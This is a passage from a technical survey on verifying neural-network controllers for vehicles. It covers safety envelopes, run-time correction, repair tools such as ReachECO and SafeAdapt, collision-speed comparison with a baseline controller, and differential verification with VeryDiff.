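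Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on the larger cruise-control network, restricted to 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. Three of them, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR, were inconclusive in every configuration. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, the length of one control cycle. N³V took 124 seconds to analyze the retrained network over the full range.

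They also tried to use NNV to show that no run leaves the invariant, which would have given a guarantee for unlimited time. NNV accepts only regions with flat sides, so they had to cut away states near the invariant's curved edge. With one choice of settings, this removed the dangerous states, and NNV "verified" even the original network, which was known to crash. Six general-purpose arithmetic solvers also failed when given the whole network as a formula. One ran out of memory, three were still running after 12 hours and two returned "unknown".

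The comparison somewhat favours N³V, which started from an envelope and an invariant that people had already proved, while the closed-loop tools had to analyse the motion themselves. But this is also the practical reason to use the method, because people do the difficult reasoning about physics only once, in a prover suited to it. Network verification alone cannot replace that reasoning. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, makes the same point about open-loop tools, which prove facts about a network's inputs and outputs without modelling the plant.

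The method cannot be used without an existing envelope. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a drone whose motion is too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools to handle currently. The study therefore had to split its goal into two weaker ones, one that does not cover the full dynamics and another that covers only a limited time.

Network size is another limit. The aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024, although comparable methods for proving safety over unlimited time had handled no more than 30. The network's inputs must also be quantities that appear in the invariant, such as distance and speed. Verifying a network that reads camera images would first require a formula that relates the pixels to the obstacle's distance.

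### Two safe controllers, two different crashes

When the real system departs from the model, the safety guarantee no longer holds for either the learned controller or the baseline, and one may fail worse than the other.

Two cars, one driven by the baseline and the other by the learned controller, obey the same envelope on an empty road. Both travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so each needs 33.3 m to stop. The envelope doesn't specify when to accelerate, and the learned controller reached 20 m/s a little sooner, so its car is 10 m further along. The proof assumes that the controller detects every obstacle before the car comes within its stopping distance. This assumption fails for both cars when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 30 m ahead of the baseline's car and 20 m ahead of the learned controller's. Both cars brake immediately, but the baseline's car hits the pedestrian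 at 6.3 m/s and the learned controller's car at 12.6 m/s, with four times the kinetic energy.

Both controllers stayed within the envelope throughout, and the inherited proof gives no reason to prefer either one. The network check does not constrain what the network does after the pedestrian appears. The car can no longer stop in time, so the invariant is false, and "invariant implies monitor" is true whatever the network does. A network that responded by accelerating at 2 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at 21.9 m/s and still pass the check.

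## What can be done when the network fails the check?

A developer whose network fails the check can retrain it, repair the parts that failed, or leave it unchanged and correct its unsafe commands while the car drives. Prebet and colleagues tried retraining and two kinds of run-time correction on the ABZ highway study. The study also shows that a network can pass 1,000 simulated runs and still fail verification badly.

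### Safe distance when the brakes vary

The dL model has two cars in one lane, the controlled car and one other. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within physical limits. The controlled car decides at irregular intervals of at most T seconds. Its braking force may vary during the trip, but its brakes can always deliver a deceleration of at least b.

Suppose the controlled car is behind, with speed v. The front car has speed w and can brake at up to B, which is at least b. Both cars have length L, and D is the distance from the front bumper of one to the front bumper of the other, so they collide when D falls below L. If both brake from now on, the controlled car needs at most v²/(2b) to stop and the front car travels at least w²/(2B). A safe state therefore has to satisfy

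D > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

This distance is enough only if the controlled car brakes immediately. If it first applies some other acceleration a for T seconds, it covers s = vT + aT²/2 before it can react. Its squared speed also changes by 2as, which changes its stopping distance by as/b. The command a is safe if

D > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)·s.

The extra term comes from the condition χ for the car and the wall. Prebet and colleagues treat two cases separately. If the car brakes harder than b, the first condition applies, because the extra force may not be available later. If the car will stop before its next decision, the formula uses the deceleration the car has chosen.

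For example, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s², L = 5 m and T = 1 s. The controlled car must brake if D is 40 m or less. It may keep its speed if D is above 40 m, and it may accelerate at 5 m/s² if D is above 65 m. If D is below 20 m, braking no longer guarantees safety.

When the controlled car is in front, the danger comes from behind, so the fallback is to accelerate. Prebet and colleagues apply the same argument from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the speed limit, to whom accelerating to the limit looks like braking to a stop.

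The network computes three scores, for braking, keeping speed and accelerating. Surrounding software carries out the action with the highest score and picks the slower action in a tie. Prebet and colleagues wrote a second dL controller with these three scores and proved that its closed loop refines the original one. The original program never changes the scores, so they had it first set all three to arbitrary values. This lets it match any scores the network produces, so the refinement loses no runs. KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in about three minutes.

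They used ModelPlex to derive a monitor from this controller, then simplified it for the case where the controlled car is behind. Inside the invariant, braking always passes the monitor. The other two actions pass if D is large enough by the formula above.

### A clean test record and 14,917 counterexample regions

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs. Prebet and colleagues reported that it never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs with normal traffic. They then checked it with N³V, the verifier from the VerSAILLE work. After 3.6 hours, the tool had listed 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chose an action the monitor forbids.

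A forbidden action may not cause a crash, because the monitor assumes the front car behaves as badly as the model allows. To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues ran simulations starting from sample inputs in these regions. They found 538 crashes in normal traffic, and braking would have avoided every one. When the front car made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

The network also failed from ordinary starting states when the front car braked. In 1,000 runs from states inside the invariant, the front car braked hard and the controlled car was limited to its guaranteed braking force. The controlled car crashed in 996 of them. The network's crash-free record in normal traffic had depended on front cars that hardly ever braked.

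### Where the simulator departs from the specification

The model-to-simulation gap between the organisers' written specification and their simulator, highway-env, has several parts:

- **Commands.** In the specification, the braking action always slows a moving car. In the supplied configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller steers towards the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when the network chooses to brake. The action for going faster can likewise slow the car down.
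- **Other drivers.** The simulated traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. Its cars rarely brake hard, so a network seldom meets an emergency stop during training.
- **Brakes.** The simulated car always brakes with full force. The specification allows less.
- **Starting states.** The simulator appears to start its runs from a small part of the states that the specification allows.

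Prebet and colleagues fixed the first problem by switching the simulator to direct acceleration commands before training the first network. The other three problems remained and probably explain most of that network's failures. They concluded that the simulator, as supplied, is not reliable for training safe controllers. They treated the specification as correct throughout, but noted that in other projects the model may be wrong instead, and there may be no document to settle the question.

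### Retraining on hard cases

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues changed the training to include what the first network's training had missed. They drew 80% of the starting states from inside the invariant. In every control cycle, there was a 15% chance that a car in the surrounding traffic would begin an emergency stop. They also simplified the task by fixing braking at 5 m/s² and shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons to speed up verification.

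The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked.

These counts show that retraining had not made the network safe, even though its crashes in tests against braking cars had fallen from 996 to none. They don't show which of the two networks is safer, because the second check covered up to five cars instead of two, and the number of regions depends on how a network divides up its inputs as well as on how often it errs.

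In 181 of the normal-traffic crashes and 40 of the others, the car would have crashed even if it had braked immediately, although the dL proof guarantees that braking from these states is safe. The discrepancy arose because the simulator approximates continuous motion by Euler's method, which moves the car in short straight steps. If each step uses the speed from the start of the step, a braking car travels too far. From 20 m/s at 5 m/s², the true stopping distance is 40 m, but ten steps a second give 41 m and a hundred steps a second give 40.1 m. The front car's distance has the same kind of error, and the two errors cancel only if both cars start at the same speed. A gap that is just sufficient in the model can therefore be too small in the simulator.

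Prebet and colleagues call these Euler crashes. They disappeared when the simulator used finer steps, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained. Coarse steps can also hide a real crash, because the same method underestimates how far an accelerating car travels.

### Correcting commands while the car drives

A run-time correction leaves the network unchanged and checks each command before the car carries it out. Three designs differ in what they do with a command that fails the check. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 35.5 m from a wall, can brake at 6 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 s. The network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², which would be safe only if the wall were at least about 36 m away.

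| Design | Command the car carries out | Collision speed if the brakes deliver only 5.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Override with the fallback | Brake at 6 m/s² | 3.1 m/s |
| Choose the best safe action from brake, coast and accelerate | Coast | 5.6 m/s |
| Change the command as little as possible | Accelerate at 0.49 m/s² | 5.8 m/s |

The last column assumes that each car brakes as hard as it can from the next decision on. If the brakes are as strong as the model predicts, all three cars stop in time. A design that interferes less with the network leaves less margin when the model is wrong.

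The simplest design overrides the network's action with a fallback. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns a verified dL model into an executable program with a monitor and a fallback. A proof about a dL model assumes exact real numbers and a controller whose choices are left open, while a processor rounds its results and runs fixed machine code. *VeriPhy* uses three theorem provers to extend the proof to cover both differences. The only remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, which further verified monitors check during operation. Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on commodity robot hardware.

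The second design, Justified Speculative Control, suits networks that rank several actions. The monitor removes the unsafe actions, and the car carries out the highest-ranked one remaining. The monitor also runs during training, so the network can learn without crashing the car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Platzer presents the main theorem from joint work with Nathan Fulton: the safety proof transfers to the learned controller if the model's differential equations are accurate. A second monitor tests that condition by comparing each new sensor reading with the motions the model allows. If the reading fits none of them, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try any action. A numerical version of the second monitor then serves as a reward that steers the learner back towards states the model describes.

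Prebet and colleagues tested both designs on their first network. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination, all starting from states inside the invariant. The table gives the mean reward (the score the network is trained to maximise) and the number of crashes.

| Traffic | Network alone | With overriding | With restricted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
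| Front car brakes hard | 5.44, 996 crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

Overriding the network reduced the reward by about 5% in normal traffic, while restricting its choice did not measurably reduce it. The restricted network kept its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the overridden one never did. Both corrections tripled the reward when the car in front braked.

The experiment was less strict than the published designs. The overriding monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's compilation guarantees. The simulator also deviated from the dL model so often that the second monitor would have switched off Justified Speculative Control in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced that monitor with a simpler test of whether the state lies inside the invariant. Even then, they had to loosen the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside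 the permitted range.

The third design is a predictive safety filter, which needs no envelope. It searches for a plan instead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, developed one for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus a bounded disturbance. The filter repeats these steps at every decision:

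1. It looks for a plan of N commands that respects all limits and ends in a set of states already known to be safe.
2. Among the possible plans, it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the network's. If the two are equal, the network's command goes through unchanged.
3. If it finds no plan, it continues with the last one it found. When that plan runs out, the system is in the known safe set, and a controller for that set takes over.

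Disturbances push the real system off the plan, so a feedback term pulls the system back and keeps the error within a fixed set. The plan stays far enough from every limit that no error in this set can cause a violation. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that the system then respects its limits for all time if it starts in the known safe set or in a state from which a plan exists.

A filter can enlarge a cautious safe set by accepting any state from which the car can return to that set within N steps. But the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every decision, and larger disturbances require larger margins. For the car and the wall, "stopped before the wall" is a suitable safe set. Braking from 20 m/s takes 3.3 s, so at ten decisions a second the plan has to be at least 34 steps long.

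### What a fallback depends on

All three designs check commands against a model, so they lose their guarantee when the model is wrong, for example on a wet road where the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes. Monitoring the environment only partly helps, because weak brakes can't be detected until the car starts braking.

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues describe this problem in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*. They ran into it with an off-road vehicle, developed for the US Army, that had to reach a given point with a given heading and speed. They proved in dL that a vehicle in a safe state stays safe under safe commands, and that a safe command exists in every safe state until the vehicle arrives. The proof took several months and was, as far as they knew, the largest safety proof done in KeYmaera X.

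Kopylov and colleagues' dL model treated the vehicle as a point that can change its steering instantly. A network trained in a similar simulation reached over 99% of the feasible waypoints there, but it drove the real vehicle poorly because that vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately. They then trained another network on a calibrated simulation. It followed planned paths more closely than the existing controller, although it sometimes accelerated too aggressively. The safety net worked in the first simulation but could not yet be applied to the real vehicle, which did not behave enough like the dL model, so the second network had no safety proof.

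A fallback also requires an available safe action. Kopylov and colleagues' theorem guarantees one only up to some deadline, which may be very short. That suits their model, where the controller can react at any moment, but a computer with a fixed cycle might react too late. The proof in the highway study covers one other car at a time. A car with traffic both ahead and behind would have to satisfy both distance conditions at once, and the two fallbacks, braking and accelerating, conflict.

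When no safe action exists, such as when a pedestrian steps out inside the stopping distance, the designs behave differently. An override still rejects everything except braking, so the car does what the baseline would do from that state. This is better than the inherited proof requires, since the proof permits any command once the invariant is false. Justified Speculative Control, in the form Prebet and colleagues tested, switches off outside the invariant, so the network can accelerate. A predictive filter finds no new plan and continues with its last one, which did not account for the pedestrian. A developer making a claim about collision speed would therefore also have to specify and check what the correction does in these states.

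Even an override that always brakes does not make the learned controller as safe as the baseline, because the override has to start from whatever state the network has put the car in.

### Repair guided by verification

Run-time correction needs the monitor for as long as the car is in use. Repair changes the controller itself, and it is harder than removing the last bad command. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 33 m from a wall, with brakes that slow it by 6 m/s², will hit the wall at 2 m/s three seconds later even if it brakes at once. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, it made its mistake at least 30 decisions before the crash, and changing only the decisions after that mistake cannot prevent the crash.

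If an envelope is available, it already marks the states from which a crash is unavoidable, so checking one decision at a time is enough. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) developed ReachECO, a method that can work without an envelope. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and give one fixed command in each. Developers can train such a controller by gradient descent, like a neural network, and then convert it exactly into a logic circuit.

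ReachECO computes, step by step, which states the closed loop can reach, with a margin for approximation error. When these states overlap the unsafe ones, it looks for other commands that avoid the crash. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches again, now requiring safety for one more step. It also records states from which it has proved a crash unavoidable, so that later searches can stop early. Different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a single controller that meets all the requirements and stays close to the original. The resulting patch changes the commands in certain cells and leaves all others unchanged.

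Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller the method returns as repaired is safe in the model, and that the method always terminates. If the search tries every command, it also finds a repair whenever the approximate reachability analysis can certify one. Retraining is not guaranteed to terminate or to find such a repair.

In a cruise-control test with a front car at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and the repairs hold for unlimited time. They took about 2 seconds when ReachECO was given the lost states in advance, and 19 seconds when it was given only the definition of a collision and could substitute only full braking. The mean reward improved from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on its failures also led to a certificate, but it took 25 seconds, needed the lost states in advance and changed about 97% of the controller's behaviour, compared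 with 8% for ReachECO. When only the unsafe states were known, a fine-tuning method without verification never reached complete safety, even in tests.

Another test used a small car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Some of those cells lay where the simulated runs almost never went. Rare crashes may be possible there, or the approximation may have been too cautious. In a spacecraft docking task, one controller passed unchanged, and two others passed after changes to 5 and 3,309 cells. The larger patch affected less than 0.001% of all cells and left the reward about the same or slightly better. The longest run took just over an hour.

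A local patch makes the new version easier to compare with the old one, since any run that avoids the changed cells is the same in both. The method does not apply directly to an ordinary neural network, whose output varies continuously with its input. For such networks, Kresse and colleagues tried an existing patching tool. It changed only 1.2% of the behaviour, but N³V could not check the patched network because it does not support that structure. The search also takes a lot of computation when mistakes occur many steps before the crash, and all the tests used systems with few state variables.

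### Updating a controller without losing its safety

A controller that has passed its check may need further training, for instance for a new city, and that training can undo what it learned before. One option is to check every new version again. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead computes in advance how far each of the network's weights may change.

One method starts from a safe network and a list of the unsafe actions in each state. It then looks for the largest range around each weight such that any network with weights in those ranges still picks a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. During later training, the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end of that range, so every version of the network stays safe on the old task.

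The network turns its scores into shares that add up to 1 and picks the action with the largest share. The certificate requires that the k actions that are safe in a given state together hold more than k/(k + 1). At least one of them then holds more than 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together hold less than that, so the network picks a safe action. With three safe actions, a combined share above 75% is enough. The condition is stricter than necessary, but the combined share varies smoothly with the weights, which makes it possible to optimise the ranges.

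Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a lake without falling into holes, which are in different places in the old and new tasks. All methods solved the new task, but only 10% of the networks trained without restrictions still avoided the holes in the old one. A standard method that penalises changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. On larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed safe but did slightly worse on the new task.

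Staying safe on the old task did not always preserve performance on it. In the other grid world, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, the reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. The certificate also gives no guarantee for the new task, whose dangers may be different.

The method requires a finite number of states and actions, but a car's speed and position vary continuously. Someone would first have to divide them into cells and prove that an action is safe from every point in a cell. The list of unsafe actions would also have to come from a control envelope, so that it includes actions that lead to a collision only later.

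## Can the collision-speed comparison be extended to a neural controller?

The (Sync) rule compares collision speeds, but only for motions written as short formulas. VerSAILLE handles neural networks and has so far been limited to yes-or-no properties, such as the absence of a collision. Comparing a neural controller's crashes with a baseline's requires the speed comparison from (Sync) and the support for networks from VerSAILLE. One objection is that a neural closed loop has no closed form, which can mean three different things.

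### Three meanings of "no closed form"

The differential equations may have no explicit solution, or none that dL can express, as with the two kinds of drag that Kolčák and colleagues compared. Invariant proofs already avoid the need for a solution.

The network may be too large for a symbolic proof. A ReLU network has a closed form made of sums, products and maxima, but the formula is enormous. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the 270 ReLUs in one of the aircraft networks allow up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations, or about 10⁸¹. Teuber and colleagues consider reasoning at this scale far beyond the purpose of dL's proof calculus. An open-loop verifier can often handle a network of this size because it rules out most combinations in bulk.

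If the plant's equations are unknown, they cannot be differentiated, and verifying the network does not reveal them. A proof then has to start from another assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the car's speed can change.

With a neural controller in a known plant, the first two obstacles usually occur together. For a car in a lane, the closed loop is x′ = v, v′ = N(x, v), where N is the network. Nobody can solve these equations or analyse N by hand. But comparing two controllers may require only an inequality about N, which a verifier can check.

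### Comparing accelerations in the same state

The following argument, like the later ones about sampling and certificates, is derived here rather than taken from a published source. It uses only elementary calculus, but it has not been checked with a theorem prover.

Let w = v²/2, the car's kinetic energy per kilogram. While the car moves forwards, the chain rule gives

dw/dx = (dw/dt)/(dx/dt) = v·a/v = a.

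Time has dropped out, so two cars can be compared at equal positions without a second clock.

Let a_L(x, v) be the acceleration under the learned controller and a_B(x, v) the acceleration under the baseline. Suppose both cars start in the same state, and w is plotted against x for each. If a_L < a_B in every state, the learned controller's curve has the smaller slope wherever the curves meet, so it can never cross from below to above. The learned controller's car is therefore no faster at any position, including the wall. This also holds if a_L ≤ a_B, provided that one of the two accelerations changes at a bounded rate as w changes, which prevents the learned controller's curve from rising above the baseline's after they touch. A ReLU network with a continuous output meets this condition as long as the car keeps moving.

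Because the comparison holds at every shared position, it also excludes a crash that the baseline would have avoided.

The drag example is a quick check, with a = −v for linear drag and a = −v² for quadratic drag. For speeds up to 1, −v ≤ −v², so the object with linear drag is never faster. Kolčák and colleagues proved this theorem with (Sync).

For continuous accelerations, the condition is also necessary to guarantee that the learned controller's car is never faster at a shared position, whatever the starting state. If a_L exceeds a_B in some state, a car that starts there is faster under the learned controller a moment later. But the condition is too strict for a claim about collision speed alone, because it rejects every controller that brakes later but harder.

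### The query for the network

To check the condition, a verifier searches for a state in which a_L(x, v) − a_B(x, v) > 0. Suppose the baseline brakes at 6 m/s² whenever an obstacle is ahead, and a network with a single ReLU outputs

a = max(0, 0.1D − 2) − 7,

where D is the distance to the wall in metres. The output is at most −6 for every D up to 30, so the network passes on that range. At 31 m it outputs −5.9 and fails. From 20 m/s and 30 m, w starts at 200. The acceleration falls steadily from −6 to −7 over the first 10 m, which removes 65, and the remaining 135 lasts another 19.3 m. The car stops 0.7 m before the wall, whereas the baseline's car hits it at 6.3 m/s.

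Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, published a general form of this query. They take a trusted baseline policy ψ₁ and a candidate policy ψ₂ and check whether

0 ≤ min f(ψ₁(x), ψ₂(x))

over all states x in a flat-sided region. Setting f = ψ₁ − ψ₂ gives the acceleration condition. If the policies and f consist of linear pieces, the search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which ReLUs are on. The baseline can be another ReLU network or a standard type of predictive controller. If the baseline switches from coasting to braking along a curve such as v² = 12D, the query needs a polynomial method like Mosaic.

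A network that passes everywhere cannot be faster than the baseline at any position, so its trips take at least as long. A developer who wants better performance would have to limit the condition to emergencies. The comparison would then start when the obstacle appears and exclude how the two controllers drove before that.

The argument also depends on motion in one dimension, because two cars that steer differently may never pass through the same position. And if the surroundings change with time, a slower car reaches a given position under different conditions.

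### What sampling does to the comparison

The derivation assumes that the car always has the acceleration the network would choose for its current state, but real controllers run periodically. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models a controller that reads the state at the start of a period, computes during that period, and applies the command throughout the next one. Each command is therefore based on a state that is one period old when the command takes effect and two periods old when the next command replaces it.

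Suppose the network outputs −6 in every state, like the baseline. It passes the query, but if its command takes effect 0.1 s late, a car at 20 m/s covers 2 m before braking. The car then has 28 m left and hits the wall at √(400 − 12·28) = 8.0 m/s instead of 6.3 m/s. To hit at the same speed as the baseline, it would have to brake at 360/56 = 6.43 m/s². If the obstacle appears just after a reading, the delay is almost two periods, and with periods of 0.1 s the collision speed rises to 9.4 m/s.

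The theorem still fails when both controllers read the state at the same times. In one example, both start at 20 m/s, 32 m from the wall, read the state every 0.1 s and respond at once. The baseline coasts while the wall is more than 30 m away and then brakes at 6 m/s². The learned controller differs only in braking at 0.1 m/s² where the baseline coasts, so its command never exceeds the baseline's in the same state.

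| | Baseline | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the next reading | 30.0000 m | 30.0005 m |
| Command | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 0.1 m/s² |
| Distance when hard braking begins | 30.0 m | 28.0 m |
| Collision speed | 6.3 m/s | 7.9 m/s |

The gentle braking leaves the car half a millimetre outside the braking zone at the decisive reading, so it brakes hard one period later and has the worse crash.

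A stricter query restores the theorem when the obstacle is known in advance. It requires the network's command to be no higher than the lowest command the baseline would give in any state the car might reach while that command is in force. The car's acceleration then never exceeds what the baseline would choose at that moment, so the original argument applies to a baseline that reacts continuously. In the example, the network would have to begin hard braking about 2 m earlier, or 4 m with the delay that Clavière and colleagues model. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, no earlier reading could have triggered the brakes, so the network has to make up for the delay by braking harder.

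Running the controller more often shortens the delay, but it can make closed-loop verification harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes earlier work in which controllers that ran more often could be verified on only a smaller part of the state space.

### A certificate for the outcome

A proof that allows late braking has to compare final outcomes instead of commands. With J_B(s) and J_L(s) again as the two controllers' collision speeds from state s, look for a function W of the state with three properties:

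1. W(s) ≤ J_B(s) at every start s in S.
2. W never increases while the learned controller drives.
3. W ≥ v at the moment of any impact.

If the learned controller's car hits the wall, then

J_L(s) = v at impact ≤ W at impact ≤ W(s) ≤ J_B(s).

If it doesn't, J_L(s) is zero and the inequality holds anyway. W is therefore enough to prove the state-by-state claim without solving the equations of motion. Squared speeds also work, because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers.

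*Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization* (Fantuzzi and Goluskin, 2019) describes the nearest published method. It bounds the largest value a quantity can reach by finding an auxiliary function that never increases along the motion and is never smaller than that quantity. The function's largest value over the starting states is then an upper limit. In one example the true maximum is about 0.30. A quadratic auxiliary function gives a limit of 1, while one of degree eight gives a limit accurate to nine significant figures. The method gives one absolute limit for a whole set of starting states and lacks property 1, which provides the comparison with a baseline.

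Changing property 1 gives conditions for the other readings of "no less safe". Because J_L(s) ≤ W(s), the learned controller is no less safe on average if the mean of W is at most the mean of J_B, and no less safe in the worst case if the largest value of W is at most the largest value of J_B.

Choosing W = J_B gives the acceleration comparison again. Properties 1 and 3 then hold automatically, and property 2 requires that handing control back to the baseline never leads to a worse crash than handing it back a moment earlier. For a baseline that brakes at b and cannot stop in time, J_B² = v² − 2bd, where d is the remaining distance. The rate of change of J_B² is 2v(a + b), which is zero or negative exactly when a ≤ −b.

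For the controller that brakes at B = 8 m/s² after a delay, we can use a different W, the squared-speed certificate W = v² − 2B(d − vτ), where τ is the remaining delay. W stays constant while the car coasts, because d and vτ shrink at the same rate, and it also stays constant while the car brakes. With τ = 0.25 s, v = 20 m/s and a baseline that brakes at 6 m/s², property 1 becomes 16(d − 5) ≥ 12d, or d ≥ 20 m, the same boundary that the synchronized equations gave.

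A certificate exists whenever the claim is true, because J_L itself has all three properties, but finding one can be hard. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a neural closed loop reaches a bad state, even for trivial plants. A network can carry out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple model of computation as powerful as any computer, and the closed loop repeats the step. The same limit applies to the comparison, because if the baseline never reaches a bad state, the learned controller is no worse only if it never reaches one either. A general method must therefore fail on some problems or rely on people to supply W.

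### The latest braking point

A network has no fixed delay to build into W, but the same idea works as a budget. Let c be the baseline's squared collision speed from the start, or zero if the baseline stops, and let B be the hardest braking the car can deliver. The learned controller has to maintain

v² − 2Bd ≤ c.

At the wall d is zero, so v² ≤ c and the crash is no worse than the baseline's. For a car that starts at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, c is 40. With B = 8, a car coasting at 20 m/s satisfies the condition while 400 − 16d ≤ 40, or d ≥ 22.5 m. It must begin full braking by that point, which it reaches after 0.375 s, the break-even delay found earlier.

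The remaining budget is c − (v² − 2Bd). It starts at 40 + 80 = 120, and driving with acceleration a uses 2(a + B) per metre. Coasting uses 16 per metre, so the budget lasts 7.5 m. Braking at 6 m/s² uses 4 per metre, and the budget lasts exactly 30 m because the baseline brakes at the same rate. Full braking uses none of the budget.

The value of c has to stay fixed from the moment the comparison begins. Suppose the software instead recomputes it as the baseline's squared collision speed from the current state, v² − 12d:

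| Distance, coasting at 20 m/s | v² − 16d | c fixed at the start | c recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −80 | 40 | 40 |
| 22.5 m | 40 | 40 | 130 |
| 10 m | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| 0 m | 400 | 40 | 400 |

The recomputed condition holds all the way to the wall, so a controller that never brakes would pass. Every metre of coasting also worsens the outcome the baseline could achieve from that point, so a comparison with the recomputed c doesn't count damage the learned controller caused itself. The certificate W = max(c, v² − 2Bd) has the three required properties only on an enlarged state that includes c as a constant.

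The budget also takes care of sampling. If the controller holds a command a for T seconds and the car covers s = vT + aT²/2 in that time, the command is acceptable when

2(a + B)·s ≤ c − (v² − 2Bd).

With c = 0 and b in place of B, this is the condition χ from the original wall proof. At 20 m/s and T = 0.1 s, each period of coasting uses 32 of the budget. The budget allows three periods, after which the car begins braking 24 m from the wall and hits it at 4.0 m/s. A forced delay uses the same budget. When the baseline would crash, the starting budget is 2(B − b)d, or 4d here, so it covers a delay of 0.1 s at 20 m/s only if the obstacle appears at least 8 m away.

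The query for a network is therefore whether its command stays within the budget in every state with v² − 2Bd ≤ c. The network can receive c as an extra input, which the surrounding software sets when an obstacle appears. A network that doesn't receive c has to pass for every c that the condition allows, including values that leave no budget. It passes only if it brakes fully whenever the car can no longer stop in time, and otherwise keeps the car able to stop by braking at 8 m/s². This behaviour is sensible, so storing c mainly helps to account for delays that the controller cannot avoid.

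The query has the form "invariant implies monitor", so VerSAILLE should be able to handle it. One would use the invariant v² − 2B(m − x) ≤ c to prove in dL that v² ≤ c whenever x = m, and treat a car that stops between decisions separately. The published VerSAILLE case studies prove that collisions don't happen, but they don't bound collision speed.

A proof of this kind depends heavily on B. Suppose the road allows braking at only 7 m/s² instead of 8. The baseline brakes at only 6 m/s², so it still hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. A controller that waits until it is 22.5 m from the wall to brake hits it at √(400 − 14·22.5) = 9.2 m/s. The acceleration comparison depends less on B, because a network that brakes at least as hard and as early as the baseline benefits from whatever grip the road has.

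### When the baseline is itself a network

Developers often shrink or retrain a network after validating it. The old network then becomes the baseline, and the query is about the difference between the two networks. The direct approach is to bound each network's output and subtract, but this discards almost everything the networks have in common. Suppose one network computes ReLU(2x) and the other ReLU(1.9x), for x between −10 and 10. Their outputs lie between 0 and 20 and between 0 and 19, so subtraction allows a difference of up to 20, although the true difference is never more than 1.

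Differential verification instead tracks the difference through the networks layer by layer. If x and y are the values that enter a layer in the two networks, the difference after multiplying by the weights W₁ and W₂ and adding the constants b₁ and b₂ is

W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the difference introduced by this layer. In the example, x − y is zero at the input and (2 − 1.9)·y lies between −1 and 1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the final bound is 1 instead of 20.

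*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool built on this principle. VeryDiff describes sets of values by zonotopes, in which each value is a constant plus a weighted sum of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. The two networks and their difference share the same unknowns, so whatever the networks have in common cancels. Each ReLU in a pair may be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine cases. VeryDiff represents six of them with linear expressions that add no new error and approximates the other three. If the resulting bound is too loose, the tool splits the input region in half and tries again.

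Among other properties, VeryDiff checks ε-equivalence, meaning that two networks' outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a region. On pruned aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved 150 cases, against 121 for the best competing tool, the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN. On networks that classify handwritten digits, it proved 352, against 175. The advantage can shrink as the two networks' weights differ more, so the method suits a lightly pruned network better than one trained from scratch.

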